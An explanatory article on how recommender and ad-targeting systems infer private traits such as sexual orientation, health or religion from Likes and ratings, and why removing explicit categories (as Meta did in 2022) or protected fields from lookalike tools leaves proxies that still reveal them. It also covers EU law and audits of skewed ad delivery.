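# Hiding private traits in recommender and ad-targeting data by removing the signals that reveal them

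## How recorded behaviour reveals traits that users never stated

Recommender systems choose which film, song, product or post to show a person next, and advertising systems choose who sees an advertisement. Both rely largely on records of what people liked, rated, watched, bought or clicked. Those records can also be used to guess people's gender, religion, politics or sexual orientation fairly accurately, even if they never told the company. For more than a decade, researchers and a few companies have tried to prevent such guesses by removing or altering the data that makes them possible.

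A private trait ("trait" for short) is a characteristic that a person may want to keep from a system. An explicit field is a data entry or targeting category that names the trait, such as a profile box for religion. A proxy is a recorded action or field that does not name the trait but is statistically associated with it. An inference is a model's estimate of a trait from other data about the person. In *Private traits and attributes are predictable from digital records of human behavior*, Kosinski, Stillwell and Graepel (2013) distinguish the data that a system records from the information that someone can predict from those data. They cite a large US retailer that used shopping records to predict which customers were pregnant and then sent them offers. Vouchers for maternity clothes could reveal a pregnancy to a woman's family when she had told nobody about it.

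An inferred trait can override what a user has stated. When YouTube announced age estimation for its US users, it said the estimate would draw on the types of video a person searches for, the categories they have watched and how long the account has existed. YouTube applies this estimate regardless of the birthday the account holder entered. It now runs the model in several other countries, including Australia, Brazil and the United Kingdom, and McConvey (2026), in *Google rolls out age inference in Canada*, reported a further extension in September 2026. An account that the model places under 18 gets modified recommendations and no personalised advertising. The system is meant to protect minors, and an adult whom the model misjudges can show a credit card or a government ID. But a company that can estimate age from viewing habits could try to estimate other traits the same way.

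### From a table of actions to a recommendation or an advertisement

The usual starting point is a user–item matrix, a table with one row per user and one column per item, recording who liked, rated or played what. Some entries are opinions users gave deliberately, such as star ratings. Others are traces of behaviour, where 1 means the person bought or watched the item and 0 means no such action is on record. Most of the table is empty. *The Impact of Cloaking Digital Footprints on User Privacy and Personalization* (Goethals, Matz and colleagues, 2023) analysed Facebook data in which the table for gender had 165,234 people and 115,326 pages, and 99.9% of its cells held no Like.

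A recommender estimates the missing entries. One way is to find people who liked the same films as a given user and see what else they liked. Another way, matrix factorisation, describes every user and every item by a short list of numbers, later called an embedding. *Matrix Factorization Techniques for Recommender Systems* (Koren, Bell and Volinsky, 2009) explains it with a user called Joe and the film *Titanic*. The average film gets 3.7 stars, *Titanic* gets 0.5 more than average, and Joe gives 0.3 less than average. This gives a prediction of 3.9 stars before accounting for Joe's taste. The system then multiplies each of Joe's numbers by the film's corresponding number and adds the products to the prediction. If *Titanic* has a value of 0.8 on one dimension and Joe has −0.5, that dimension lowers the prediction by 0.4 stars, to 3.5.

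The dimensions have no preset meanings. The system adjusts all the numbers until the predicted ratings come close to the known ones, with a penalty on large values to keep it from merely memorising the data. When Koren and colleagues factorised the Netflix ratings, the first dimension had lowbrow comedies and horror films aimed at a male or adolescent audience at one end, and serious films with strong female leads at the other. A viewer's position on that dimension is presumably a decent proxy for gender. The system found the dimension from star ratings alone, because it helps to predict them.

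Advertising systems often use something simpler. Chen, Fraiberger and colleagues (2016), in *Enhancing Transparency and Control when Drawing Data-Driven Inferences about Individuals*, describe a linear score. The model attaches a weight to each Like, positive if the Like points towards the trait and negative if it points away. A user's score is the sum of the weights of the Likes they have:

score = β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + … + βⱼxⱼ

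where x is 1 for a Like that the user has and 0 for one that they lack. The advertiser targets everyone above a cutoff, which Chen and colleagues set so as to catch the top 10% of users. A cutoff of this kind sweeps in many people without the trait. In their data 4.6% of the men with a known orientation were gay, so even a perfect ranking would have filled more than half of the top tenth with men who were not.

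Ad targeting can also depend on a trait that the advertiser never names. Goethals and colleagues point out that a model that predicts who is likely to respond to an advertisement can come to rely on Likes associated with being gay, even when the system has no category called "gay".

The Likes and ratings that point to a trait also carry information about taste, so removing them tends to make recommendations worse. This reduces the data's utility, meaning how well they serve their purpose, which is usually to produce accurate recommendations or predictions that the user wants. In their survey *Privacy in Social Media*, Beigi and Liu (2018) describe many proposed defences as attempts to manage this trade-off between privacy and utility.

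### How researchers score a guess

Three measures recur in this literature. The first two grade the inference, so a defender wants them low, while the third grades the recommendations.

AUC is the chance that a classifier gives a random person with the trait a higher score than a random person without it. Guessing yields 0.5 and a perfect ranking yields 1. Kosinski and colleagues obtained an AUC of 0.88 for telling gay from straight men, and their abstract describes this as discriminating correctly "in 88% of cases". This is easy to misread, because each case is a pair of men, one gay and one straight. An AUC of 0.88 allows a cutoff that flags about 80% of gay men and 20% of straight men. In their sample 4.3% of men were gay, so out of 1,000 men this cutoff would flag 34 of the 43 who are gay and 191 of the 957 who are not. Only about 15% of the flagged men would be gay. Kosinski and colleagues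 note that wrong predictions can also endanger people.

Balanced accuracy corrects for groups of unequal size. In a sample where 70% of users are men, always answering "man" is right 70% of the time but reveals nothing. Balanced accuracy averages the share of correct answers in each group, so always answering "man" scores 0.5. The documentation for *balanced_accuracy_score*, a function in the programming library scikit-learn, gives an example with six cases. The classifier gets three of four right in one group and one of two in the other, so its balanced accuracy is the average of 0.75 and 0.5, or 0.625, while its plain accuracy is 0.67.

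NDCG measures how well a list of recommendations is ranked. Each relevant item adds to a total, and items lower in the list add less. An item in first place adds 1, one in second adds 0.63, and one in third adds 0.5. Dividing the total by the highest total that any ordering could reach gives a score between 0 and 1. If the only relevant film is in third place, the NDCG is 0.5. If a defence lowers NDCG, users are finding what they want further down the list or not at all.

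### What Facebook Likes gave away

Most of what follows refers back to an early study by Kosinski and colleagues. It used data from 58,466 volunteers in the United States who had used a Facebook application called myPersonality and shared their profiles, Likes and test results. The table matching people to their Likes had 55,814 columns, one for each distinct Like, and about ten million filled cells. The mean number of Likes per person was 170, and the median was 68.

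The researchers deliberately used ordinary methods. They reduced each person's Likes to 100 numbers (30 for a few traits with less data) using singular-value decomposition, a close relative of the factorisation described above. They then fitted a standard regression from those numbers to each trait. They repeated this ten times, each time holding back a tenth of the people to test the model on.

| Trait | Where the true answers came from | AUC |
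|---|---|---|
| African American or Caucasian American | Researchers looking at profile pictures | 0.95 |
| Male or female | Facebook profile | 0.93 |
| Gay or straight, men | "Interested in" field of the profile | 0.88 |
| Democrat or Republican | Facebook profile | 0.85 |
| Christian or Muslim | Facebook profile | 0.82 |
| Lesbian or straight, women | "Interested in" field of the profile | 0.75 |
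| Relationship status; use of alcohol, drugs or cigarettes | Profile; online surveys | 0.65 to 0.73 |
| Parents together until the user was 21 | Online survey | 0.60 |

For traits measured on a scale, the researchers found that predicted and actual values correlated at 0.75 for age, 0.43 for the personality trait Openness and 0.39 for intelligence, but only 0.17 for satisfaction with life. The Openness result is better than it looks, because when people take the same questionnaire twice, their two scores correlate at only 0.50.

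The predictions relied mostly on Likes that don't name the trait. Fewer than 5% of the users labelled gay had Likes for explicitly gay pages such as "Being Gay" or the "No H8 Campaign", so the model had to rely on popular pages weakly associated with being gay, like "Britney Spears" or "Desperate Housewives". Some predictive Likes have no obvious connection to the trait. For example, liking "Curly Fries" was among the best predictors of high intelligence. Even one random Like gave a prediction somewhat better than chance, and each further Like improved it by less than the one before.

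This finding is the main reason to doubt that deleting explicit entries will do much to hide a trait. Banning every openly gay page from the model would leave more than 95% of the gay users' records unchanged. Facebook later withdrew targeting categories such as "Gay Pride", but that step has the same limitation.

Later work has mostly confirmed the 2013 figures. On a larger version of the myPersonality data, with 220,489 people, Goethals and colleagues report AUCs of 0.95 for gender, 0.89 for gay men and 0.78 for lesbians. In *Predicting individual-level income from Facebook profiles*, Matz, Menges and colleagues (2019) used Likes and status updates from 2,623 Americans to predict income, with a correlation of up to 0.43. For personality, *Applying explainable artificial intelligence methods to models for diagnosing personal traits* cites a meta-analysis by Azucar and colleagues in which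 correlations ranged from 0.29 for Agreeableness to 0.40 for Extraversion. A correlation of 0.40 accounts for 16% of the variation between people, which is useful for targeting ads at a million people but is a poor basis for judging any one of them.

The researchers could test predictions of sexual orientation only on men who had stated whom they were interested in. Men who keep this private may also be more careful about what they like, so the model could well be less accurate for them. The size of any such drop in accuracy can't be measured from these studies, or from more data of the same kind.

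### Five Likes, worked through

An invented example shows why a trait can still be inferred after signals are deleted. Suppose that 5% of users have the trait, and that one user has five Likes, each three times as common among people with the trait as among people without it. Suppose also that the Likes are independent within each group, meaning that having one doesn't change the probability of having any of the others.

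Without any Likes, the odds that a user has the trait are 5 to 95, or 1 to 19. Each Like multiplies the odds by three, so five Likes multiply them by 243. The odds are then 243 to 19, a probability of about 93%. Hiding one of these Likes from the model divides the odds by three.

| Likes the model can use | Odds | Estimated chance of the trait |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 243 to 19 | 93% |
| 4 | 81 to 19 | 81% |
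| 3 | 27 to 19 | 59% |
| 2 | 9 to 19 | 32% |
| 1 | 3 to 19 | 14% |
| 0 | 1 to 19 | 5% |

So hiding two Likes leaves the trait more likely than not, and hiding three brings the estimate down to about 32%, still six times the starting figure. (Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, and the result is the advertiser's linear score, with a weight of log 3 on every Like.)

Deleting the trait's own column from the table doesn't change the calculation, which used only the share of people with the trait, the ratio of three, and this user's Likes. The column was useful earlier, for learning the ratio. A company that deletes the column but keeps the trained model still has the ratio, and if it deletes the model too, anyone with a modest labelled sample can learn the ratio again. Kosinski and colleagues got their best result, 0.95 for ethnic origin, from labels they had assigned by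 looking at the profile pictures of 7,000 users.

This calculation assumes that Likes are independent, but actual Likes often are not. If the five Likes were for five pages about one singer, and everyone who liked one liked them all, together they would provide only as much evidence as one Like, and the correct estimate would be 14%. Naive Bayes, a common type of classifier that assumes independence, would still return 93%. Chen and colleagues observed this double counting in their Facebook data. Overlap also makes the trait harder to hide. A correct model would still give 14% after the user hid four of the five pages, because the remaining page would carry the whole signal.

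### Who is guessing, and where a signal can be removed

In this literature, an "attacker" is whoever tries to infer the trait, with or without bad intent. The platform itself is the best-placed attacker because it holds the full table, trains the models and usually decides whether there will be any defence.

Others may buy, steal or download the data. Facebook Likes, for example, were public by default in 2013. Netflix removed names and other identifying details from the film ratings of 500,000 subscribers before releasing them for a prize competition, but researchers matched records in the release to public profiles on the film site IMDb. Beigi and Liu's survey, which recounts this case, calls such matching identity disclosure. Attribute disclosure means learning something new about a person from released data, such as their gender, and removing names does not prevent it.

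An outside observer may see only the recommendations or advertisements that a person receives. *Multi-Scenario User Profile Construction via Recommendation Lists* (2026) reports inferring traits from such outputs using MovieLens-1m, a standard set of film ratings. The best accuracy was 0.76 for gender, 0.47 for age in seven bands and 0.21 for occupation among twenty-one categories. These are plain accuracies, which can look high when some groups have many more users than others.

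Attackers also differ in whether they adapt. A fixed attacker uses a model trained on unaltered data, while a retrained attacker trains on data to which the defence has already been applied. A defence tested only against a fixed attacker may be worse than none. Suppose the user with five independent Likes, like others with the trait, tries to blend in by adding a decoy Like that 30% of people without the trait have but only 10% of people with it. A fixed attacker counts the decoy as evidence against the trait, and the estimate drops from 93% to 81%. But if everyone with the trait adds the decoy, it appears in 100% of their records and still in 30% of the others. A retrained attacker therefore counts it as evidence for the trait, and the estimate rises to 98%.

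A defender can remove signals from profile fields, recorded actions, the trained model or the platform's outputs, but each approach leaves some attackers unaffected. Deleting a field stops people from selecting on it directly but, as the example showed, prevents little else. Recorded actions can be cloaked or obfuscated. Cloaking withholds chosen actions from a model as if the user had never taken them, while obfuscation adds or removes items in the record itself. If the platform does the cloaking, the user has to trust it, because the hidden Likes are still on its servers. Users who obfuscate their own data before sending it don't need that trust. A defender can also try to remove the trait from the trained model's embeddings, which helps against someone who obtains the embeddings but not against someone who has the original table. Finally, the platform can change its outputs so that the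 films or advertisements on the screen reveal less to an observer, though the platform still knows as much as it did before.

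## Facebook's removal of sensitive categories from ad targeting

The simplest of these defences is to delete the field. Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, tried this on a large scale in 2022. Its Detailed Targeting menu let advertisers pick an audience by interests, which Facebook inferred from what people did on the platform. Carolyn Chen (2021) announced in a notice to developers, *Updating Meta’s Detailed Targeting options starting January 19, 2022*, that Meta would remove options referring to causes, organisations or public figures connected with health, race or ethnicity, political affiliation, religion or sexual orientation, such as "Chemotherapy", "LGBT culture", "Catholic Church" and "Jewish holidays". Most campaigns already using such options could run until 17 March 2022.

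Meta said it removed the options to match people's changing expectations of how advertisers reach them, and because civil rights experts and policymakers had pressed it to stop advertisers from abusing the options. Popular Science's *Facebook is making a big change in how it serves ads* quotes Graham Mudd, then a Meta vice president, as saying that the options reflected "people's interactions with content" and not personal attributes. Mudd presumably meant this as reassurance, but it also shows how little Meta was deleting, since a category like "LGBT culture" was a label on a group of proxies, and Meta kept the record of interactions when it removed the label. The privacy group EPIC objected at once, in *Facebook to Limit Ad Targeting for ‘Sensitive’ Characteristics* (2021), that the change fell well short because targeting based on personal data would continue.

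*Facebook to Eliminate More Than 5,000 Ad Targeting Options* (Vanian, 2018) reported an earlier round of removals, also meant to prevent discrimination. In 2020 Facebook dropped its "multicultural affinity" categories after The Markup, a news organisation that investigates technology companies, found a job advertisement aimed at people with an "African-American" affinity. The Markup's *Facebook Got Rid of Racial Ad Categories. Or Did It?* (2021) described advertisers using many substitutes, including "African-American culture" and "Asian Culture".

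### What The Markup found in 2022

The Markup's reporters started collecting potentially sensitive terms in late October 2021, before the new removals. Some came from Citizen Browser, a paid panel of Facebook users who share their news feeds with the organisation. Others were related interests that Facebook's advertising tool suggested when someone typed in a sensitive one. The reporters used Facebook's audience estimates to calculate how much the audiences for each pair of interests overlapped. They searched for every term again at the end of January 2022. The Markup published the results that May in *Facebook Promised to Remove “Sensitive” Ads. Here’s What It Left Behind* (2022).

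| Removed | Still on sale | Measured overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Hispanic culture | Spanish language | None given |
| BET (Black Entertainment Television) | BET Hip Hop Awards | 99% |
| Gay pride | RuPaul's Drag Race | More than 13 million shared users |
| Fox News Channel | Judge Jeanine Piro (a Fox News personality) | 86% of Piro's audience |
| Tea Party Patriots | Tea party; The Tea Party | None given |
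| Autism Awareness | Epidemiology of autism | None given |
| Diabetes mellitus awareness | Sugar substitute | None given |

Companies were already using these substitutes. Starbucks advertised a pistachio latte to people interested in "Contemporary R&B", "telenovela", "Spanish language" and "K-pop". Medtronic, a medical device company, advertised an insulin pen to people interested in "Sugar substitute", though it later told The Markup that it had stopped. Facebook had advertised its own groups to people interested in the magazine *Vibe*, which The Markup counted as a substitute for the deleted Black audiences.

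A high overlap means that a substitute reaches the same kind of people as the deleted category, but not necessarily as many of them. If a deleted category held a million users and its substitute holds 50,000, a 99% overlap recovers only 49,500 people, or about 5% of the original audience. An advertiser would then have to combine several substitutes. Overlap figures also compare one interest with another and don't measure the trait itself. Many people who enjoy *RuPaul's Drag Race* are straight, as were some of the people Facebook had tagged with "Gay pride".

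Facebook would not tell The Markup how it decides which options are sensitive. A spokesperson called the removals "an ongoing process" and said the company would remove more options it judged sensitive. Facebook then quietly deleted "telenovela", "BET Hip Hop Awards", "RuPaul's Drag Race" and "Judge Jeanine Piro", all of which The Markup had listed in its request for comment.

### Why deleting categories one by one fails

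After each deletion, the next-best proxy becomes the best one available. This cycle could continue for a long time, since Kosinski and colleagues' predictions relied mostly on Likes that don't name the trait. Aleksandra Korolova, a computer scientist then at the University of Southern California, told The Markup that everyone in the field could see that removing terms was "not a complete solution".

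Meta could have caught "BET Hip Hop Awards" before any journalist did by running The Markup's overlap test on every remaining option, since the test requires only audience sizes, which Meta already had. But it would still have had to choose a cutoff. A strict cutoff would remove many of the options, including some like "Spanish language" that a language school has good reason to want, while a loose one would leave many weak proxies. Advertisers can combine these by requiring several interests at once, and the example of the five Likes showed that a few weak proxies together can indicate a trait quite strongly.

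Removing every sensitive category from the targeting menu would still leave the delivery system, which decides who within the advertiser's chosen audience sees an advertisement. Suppose a firm advertises a glucose monitor to all adults, of whom 10% have diabetes. Among the first 10,000 people to see it, 2% of those with diabetes click, against 0.1% of the others. That makes 20 clicks from people with diabetes and 9 from everyone else, so about 69% of those who click have the condition. The delivery model identifies Likes that are more common among the people who clicked and shows the advertisement to others who have them. It has learned to find people with diabetes, although nobody at the firm or at Meta selected a health category. In the same way, it would learn to find a politician's supporters from clicks on a fundraising appeal, or gay people from clicks on an advertisement for a gay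 dating app.

Advertisers rely more on Meta's automated targeting each year. Meta began another round of removals in 2024 because some options touched on sensitive topics, while others were little used, redundant or too narrow, according to MediaPost's *Meta To Remove More Detailed Targeting Options Deemed 'Sensitive'*. MediaPost's *Meta Further Consolidates Ad-Targeting Options* reports that a later round in 2025 merged more options and pushed advertisers towards automated targeting. Meta had reported that the median cost per conversion (a purchase or other action that the advertiser wants) was 22.6% lower without detailed targeting exclusions. According to Social Media Today, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, has talked of automating the whole process, so that a business would supply little more than a web address. A shorter menu therefore suits Meta's commercial plans, and users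 can tell very little from it about what the delivery model has learned.

When Meta announced the 2022 removals, it also pointed advertisers to other tools. Advertising Law Updates' *Facebook Announces Removal of Targeting Options Related to Sensitive Topics* describes these tools, including uploaded customer lists and "lookalike" audiences of people who resemble an advertiser's existing customers. A clinic could upload its patient list and target similar people without using a "Chemotherapy" category.

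Meta went further for teenagers. Its *Continuing to Create Age-Appropriate Ad Experiences for Teens* (2023) announced that advertisers could no longer target teenagers by gender, and that the posts and pages teenagers follow would stop influencing the ads they see, leaving only age and location. This removes the recorded actions from ad selection, not just the category names, so a Like for a drag show cannot affect which ad a 15-year-old gets. Location can still be a proxy, for instance for ethnicity in a segregated city, but it replaces thousands of signals. As a result, the ads hardly reflect a teenager's interests, a tradeoff Meta has not accepted for adults.

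### The complaint that the removals went too far

Some organisations had used the deleted categories for purposes that few people would object to. A charity that runs a lung cancer helpline, for example, would probably miss "Lung cancer awareness". Meta conceded in November 2021 that the change might hurt some of these organisations, according to Inquirer Technology's *Facebook plans to remove thousands of sensitive ad-targeting options*. Climate campaigners and medical researchers later complained that they could no longer reach the relevant people.

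The most detailed example in The Markup's article is SMASH Labs, a research group that recruits gay and bisexual men for medical studies through Facebook. When it could no longer target "LGBT culture", it switched to pop culture terms such as "RuPaul's Drag Race", and recruitment stayed steady. Daniel Carr, its recruitment consultant, said that the change had made the work more complicated but had "not actually changed anything" otherwise. Because the substitutes worked, the removal gave gay men little extra privacy. Removing a category tends to protect people only when advertisers have no good substitute, and then it also stops charities from reaching them. Organisations with little money and no marketing staff are probably the least able to find a substitute.

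Legitimate advertisers can also depend on the same inference that worries privacy campaigners. ClinLife, a clinical trial company in Germany, advertised to people Facebook had tagged as interested in type 2 diabetes or chronic lung disease. The Markup reported that a ClinLife representative told a German newspaper that this strategy assumes the tagged people have the disease.

### European law on traits that data reveal indirectly

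European Union law protects data according to what they can reveal, whatever a company calls them. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) prohibits processing "special categories" of personal data unless an exception applies, such as explicit consent. These categories include ethnic origin, political opinions, religious beliefs, trade union membership, health and sexual orientation.

The leading case on inferred traits, C-184/20, concerned a Lithuanian disclosure law, not advertising. The law required the heads of publicly funded bodies to declare their private interests, and an ethics commission to publish most of each declaration online, including the name of a spouse or partner. The name is not sensitive in itself, but it can reveal sexual orientation, as when a man names a male partner. In 2022 the CJEU, the EU's highest court, had to decide whether data that reveal a trait only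 through "comparison or deduction" belong to the special categories.

The GDPR's wording left it unclear whether all inferred sensitive traits get special protection. It prohibits processing data "revealing" a person's ethnicity, politics or religion, but data "concerning" their health or sexual orientation. "Concerning" suggests a more direct link than "revealing", so a literal reading would give special protection to an inferred religion but not to an inferred sexual orientation. The Court rejected this distinction because the GDPR's own definition of health data uses the word "reveal" and the law aims at a high level of protection. It concluded that publishing data liable to disclose someone's sexual orientation indirectly counts as processing special-category data. The law firm Matheson's *CJEU Expands Scope of "Special Category Data"* explains that companies therefore need a second legal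 justification for processing such data, besides the usual one.

A partner's name makes the deduction almost certain, whereas a Like only changes its probability. Two later judgments apply the rule to data closer to what advertisers use. In *Meta Platforms v Bundeskartellamt* (2023), the Court held that records of visits to websites or apps connected with a sensitive category can fall under the prohibition, even if the company was not looking for sensitive information or the information is incorrect. In *Lindenapotheke* (2024), it treated online orders for pharmacy-only medicines as health data even though the buyer may be shopping for someone else. Neither judgment sets a minimum strength for the association. Even one random Like improves a guess slightly, so applying the rule literally could make nearly all behavioural data special-category data.

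Article 26(3) of the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, forbids platforms to show people advertisements based on profiling that uses special-category data. The GDPR allows a company to process such data with explicit consent, but Article 26(3) has no exception for consent. Read together with C-184/20, it should cover "BET Hip Hop Awards" as well as "BET", and arguably also a delivery model that has come to rely on closely associated Likes. In an early case involving proxies, the European Commission announced in June 2024 that LinkedIn had stopped letting advertisers in the EU target people by their membership of LinkedIn groups, after civil society organisations complained that this could reveal sensitive traits. The change covered all groups, so nobody had to judge them one by one.

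### The Digital Omnibus

In November 2025 the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the GDPR and other digital laws. A leaked draft would have limited special-category data to data that "directly reveal" a trait. According to Digital Watch's *The future of EU data protection under the Omnibus Package*, a statement such as "I am Muslim" would have stayed protected, but a pattern of visits to a health clinic or a political website would not. In IAPP's *European Commission proposes significant reforms to GDPR, AI Act*, a lawyer calls this a step back from the *Lindenapotheke* ruling. The change would probably have weakened the advertising ban too, since Article 26(3) takes its categories from the GDPR.

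The Commission deleted the limit before publishing the proposal, as Mondaq's *EU Digital Omnibus proposals to reform data and AI laws* notes. Newman (2025) reports in *EDPB chair relieved changes to sensitive data scope dropped from GDPR amendments* that Anu Talus, who chaired the board of European data protection authorities, was "quite relieved" at the deletion. But the published version added an exception for developing and operating AI systems, subject to safeguards. The digital rights network EDRi (2026) objects that sensitive data could stay in an AI system wherever removing them would take disproportionate effort. It says this would weaken protection for both explicit and inferred data.

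The member states agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* reports that the position allows the use of sensitive data for training AI models and for biometric verification, with new safeguards. In *AI* (2026), the campaign group noyb attacks a different clause, which it reads as letting companies treat almost any use of personal data "in the context of AI" as lawful without asking for consent. If that reading is right, the clause could help a company justify training a delivery model on years of Likes. It would not by itself lift the ban in Article 26(3), which applies even to data that a platform holds lawfully.

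The European Parliament has not yet agreed its position, and final negotiations cannot start until it does. In December 2026, the Swedish business federation Svenskt Näringsliv reported in *Digital Omnibus* that the Parliament's talks had paused because of a split within the EPP, the largest political group. For now, both the Court's ruling and Article 26(3) stand.

### Advertisements based on AI chats

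Conversations with AI assistants are a newer source of signals for ad targeting, and companies have again responded by excluding lists of sensitive topics. In October 2025 Meta announced that from 16 December it would use people's conversations with its assistant, Meta AI, to choose which posts and advertisements to show them. Someone who chats about hiking might then see advertisements for hiking boots. Meta said it would not use conversations about religious or philosophical beliefs, sexual orientation, political views, health, racial or ethnic origin, or trade union membership to show advertisements. This list closely follows the GDPR's special categories, although Meta left the EU out of the launch.

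In January 2026, OpenAI said that ads in ChatGPT could not appear near sensitive or regulated topics such as health, mental health or politics, or in the accounts of users it believed to be under 18. These rules mainly govern where an ad appears, while Meta's rule governs which conversations can influence the choice of ad. When OpenAI began testing ads in February, it said it could also match them to a user's past chats. Keeping ads out of a conversation about depression therefore does not, on its own, stop that conversation from affecting which ads the user later sees next to a recipe.

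Both rules have the same weakness as the old Facebook menu. Suppose a user asks an assistant about sugar substitutes one week, about socks that don't leave marks the next, and later about snacks to keep in the car. A filter could reasonably class these as questions about cooking, clothes and travel, but together they suggest diabetes. A delivery model that learns from clicks could pick up the pattern without using any conversation marked as health.

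One advantage of an AI filter over a fixed list of names is that it can read the whole conversation, so it could recognise that a question about what to cook after sunset during Ramadan touches on religion. A company could also have it look for combinations of topics that are harmless on their own. But a filter strict enough to catch the question about sugar substitutes would also withhold grocery advertisements from many people who are just on a diet.

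## Facebook's audience tool without protected fields

When Meta deleted its sensitive interest categories, it recommended lookalike audiences to advertisers, which don't depend on categories. An advertiser uploads a list of people, such as its customers, with their names, email addresses or phone numbers. Facebook matches the entries to accounts and looks for other users who share "common qualities" with them. The advertiser chooses a country and an audience size, from 1% to 10% of its population, but doesn't have to say what the people on the list have in common.

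US law bans discrimination in advertising homes, jobs and credit, and this tool could easily produce it. A landlord whose tenants are all white could upload the tenant list and reach mostly white people. In 2016 ProPublica, a non-profit news organisation, revealed that Facebook let housing advertisers exclude African Americans. The National Fair Housing Alliance, a civil rights group, and others sued Facebook in March 2018. In a settlement a year later, Facebook agreed to change the tool for housing, job and credit ads, and it called the new version Special Ad Audiences. It could not use a person's age, gender, relationship status, religious views, school, political views, "interested in" entry or ZIP code (the US postcode). It could still use country, region, profession, field of study and online behaviour.

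### The audit of Special Ad Audiences

Sapiezynski, Ghosh and colleagues (2019), in *Algorithms that "Don't See Color"*, tested how much difference deleting the fields made. They used public voter records from New York and North Carolina, which give each voter's gender, age and address and, in North Carolina, race. They uploaded lists of 10,000 voters of known make-up, such as all women, and created a lookalike audience and a Special Ad audience from each list, both of the smallest size. They could run the same bland ad for Google Search to both audiences because Facebook did not check whether ads labelled as housing, job or credit ads really were.

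Facebook tells advertisers the age and gender of the people who see an ad, but not their race or politics. To measure those traits, the researchers used Facebook's estimates of how many people an ad could reach. In one example, Facebook estimated that an ad could reach 81,000 people on a large list of white voters and 397,000 people in a lookalike audience. Excluding the listed white voters from the lookalike audience lowered its estimate by 37,000, so the audience contained about 46% of the reachable white voters on the list. The researchers then did the same with Black voters and compared the two percentages.

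| Uploaded list | Measure | Lookalike | Special Ad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | Women among people who saw the ad | 96% | 91% |
| Men | Men among people who saw the ad | Over 99% | Over 95% |
| Aged 18–24 | Same age group among people who saw the ad | 89% | 88% |
| Aged 65 and over | Same age group among people who saw the ad | 66% | 49% |
| Black voters | Black voters included; white voters included | 61%; 16% | 62%; 12% |
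| White voters | White voters included; Black voters included | 42%; 17% | 36%; 10% |
| Democrats | Democrats included; Republicans included | 52%; 32% | 42%; 26% |
| Republicans | Republicans included; Democrats included | 50%; 28% | 47%; 25% |

Deleting the fields made the most difference for older people, and very little for gender or the youngest adults. For race, the Special Ad audience in the table was more skewed than the lookalike audience. When built from a list of Black people, it included Black voters at about five times the rate of white voters, compared with just under four times for the lookalike audience. When the researchers repeated this with 20 lists for each race, the Special Ad audiences were slightly less skewed than the lookalike audiences. The race and party figures cover only the North Carolina voters in these audiences. The researchers did not know the race or party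 of most members, so the overall skew could be different.

They also acted as an employer seeking people like its current staff, using Facebook as the example. They generated every address of two to five letters ending in @fb.com, about 12 million, and Facebook matched 11,000 of them to accounts. They then showed a job ad to two Special Ad audiences, one built from these employees and the other from random phone numbers. Men made up 88% of the people who saw the ad in the employee-based audience and 54% in the other. Men aged 25 to 34 made up 48% in the employee-based audience and 15% in the other. Some of this skew may have come from profession and field of study, which the settlement had left in place and which are probably good proxies for gender at a software company.

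Sapiezynski and colleagues thought that Facebook had deleted the fields as agreed in the settlement and that the skew was a natural result of how such systems work.

### How a similarity model rebuilds a deleted field

Facebook's model is not public, but a simple invented one shows how this can happen. Suppose half of all users are women, and each of three pages is liked by 30% of women and 10% of men, with Likes independent within each gender. A firm uploads a list that contains only women, and the model has no gender field.

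The model first compares the people on the list with users in general. Each page is liked by 30% of the list but only 20% of all users, so the model gives each page a positive weight. It then adds up the weights of the pages each user likes. Users who like all three pages score highest, and they make up 2.7% of women and 0.1% of men, or 1.4% of all users. The tool selects only the top 1%, so the whole audience comes from this group, and about 96% of the audience are women.

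The firm's uploaded list replaces the missing gender column by giving the model thousands of examples of women, from which it can learn which Likes go with being a woman. If the list were half men, each page would have Likes from 20% of the list and 20% of everyone else, and the model would give the pages no weight. The model can learn this pattern even if the firm doesn't intend it to or know that its list is skewed.

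Deleting the strongest proxies as well might not help. A Like for one of these pages raises the chance that a user is a woman from 50% to only 75%, but weak proxies add up, as in the example of the five Likes. Under a rule that the US housing department proposed in August 2019, a company accused of discrimination could have defended its model by showing that the inputs did not rely on "substitutes or close proxies" for protected traits and that the model predicted something legitimate, such as credit risk. None of the three pages looks like a close proxy on its own. Sapiezynski and colleagues argued that their results showed that the rule's approach was flawed.

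### Skewed delivery to a balanced audience

An ad can reach a skewed audience even when the advertiser targets a balanced one. Ali, Sapiezynski and colleagues (2019), in *Discrimination through optimization*, found this on Facebook even with highly inclusive targeting. In their tests, Facebook showed ads for supermarket jobs mainly to women and ads for lumber jobs mainly to men, although both sets of ads had the same target audience.

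They found that both the content of an ad and the advertiser's budget contributed to the skew. Content matters because Facebook predicts which users will find an ad relevant. Budget matters because ads compete in auctions for each space on a user's screen. If other advertisers bid more for women, for example, an ad with a small budget will be shown mostly to men.

Sapiezynski and colleagues saw the same effect with the Special Ad audience built from random phone numbers. The people shown an ad for supermarket jobs were 72% women, while those shown an ad for jobs in artificial intelligence were 66% men. So even if the audience tool had reproduced no skew, much of the problem would have remained.

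### The 2022 settlement and the Variance Reduction System

The U.S. Department of Justice sued Meta over the audience tool and the delivery system in June 2022. The department called the suit its first case on algorithmic bias under the Fair Housing Act, which bans housing discrimination. Meta denied wrongdoing and settled the same day. The department's *Settlement Agreement* (2022) required Meta to withdraw Special Ad Audiences and lookalike audiences for housing ads by the end of the year. Meta also paid $115,054, the maximum penalty under the Act at the time, according to the department's page about the case.

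For delivery, Meta had to build what it calls the Variance Reduction System (VRS), which compares the people who could have seen a housing ad with those who did. The eligible audience is everyone who fits the advertiser's targeting and has seen any ad on Meta's platforms in the past 30 days, with each person weighted by how many ads they saw. The system works out each group's share of this audience and its share of the ad's impressions, meaning the times that Meta displayed the ad. The difference between the two is the ad's variance (not the variance of ordinary statistics):

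variance = ½ × the sum over all groups of |eligible share − delivered share|

If women make up 50% of the eligible audience but receive 62% of the impressions, the variance is ½ × (0.12 + 0.12), or 12%. Meta would have to move 12% of all impressions from women to men to remove the gap.

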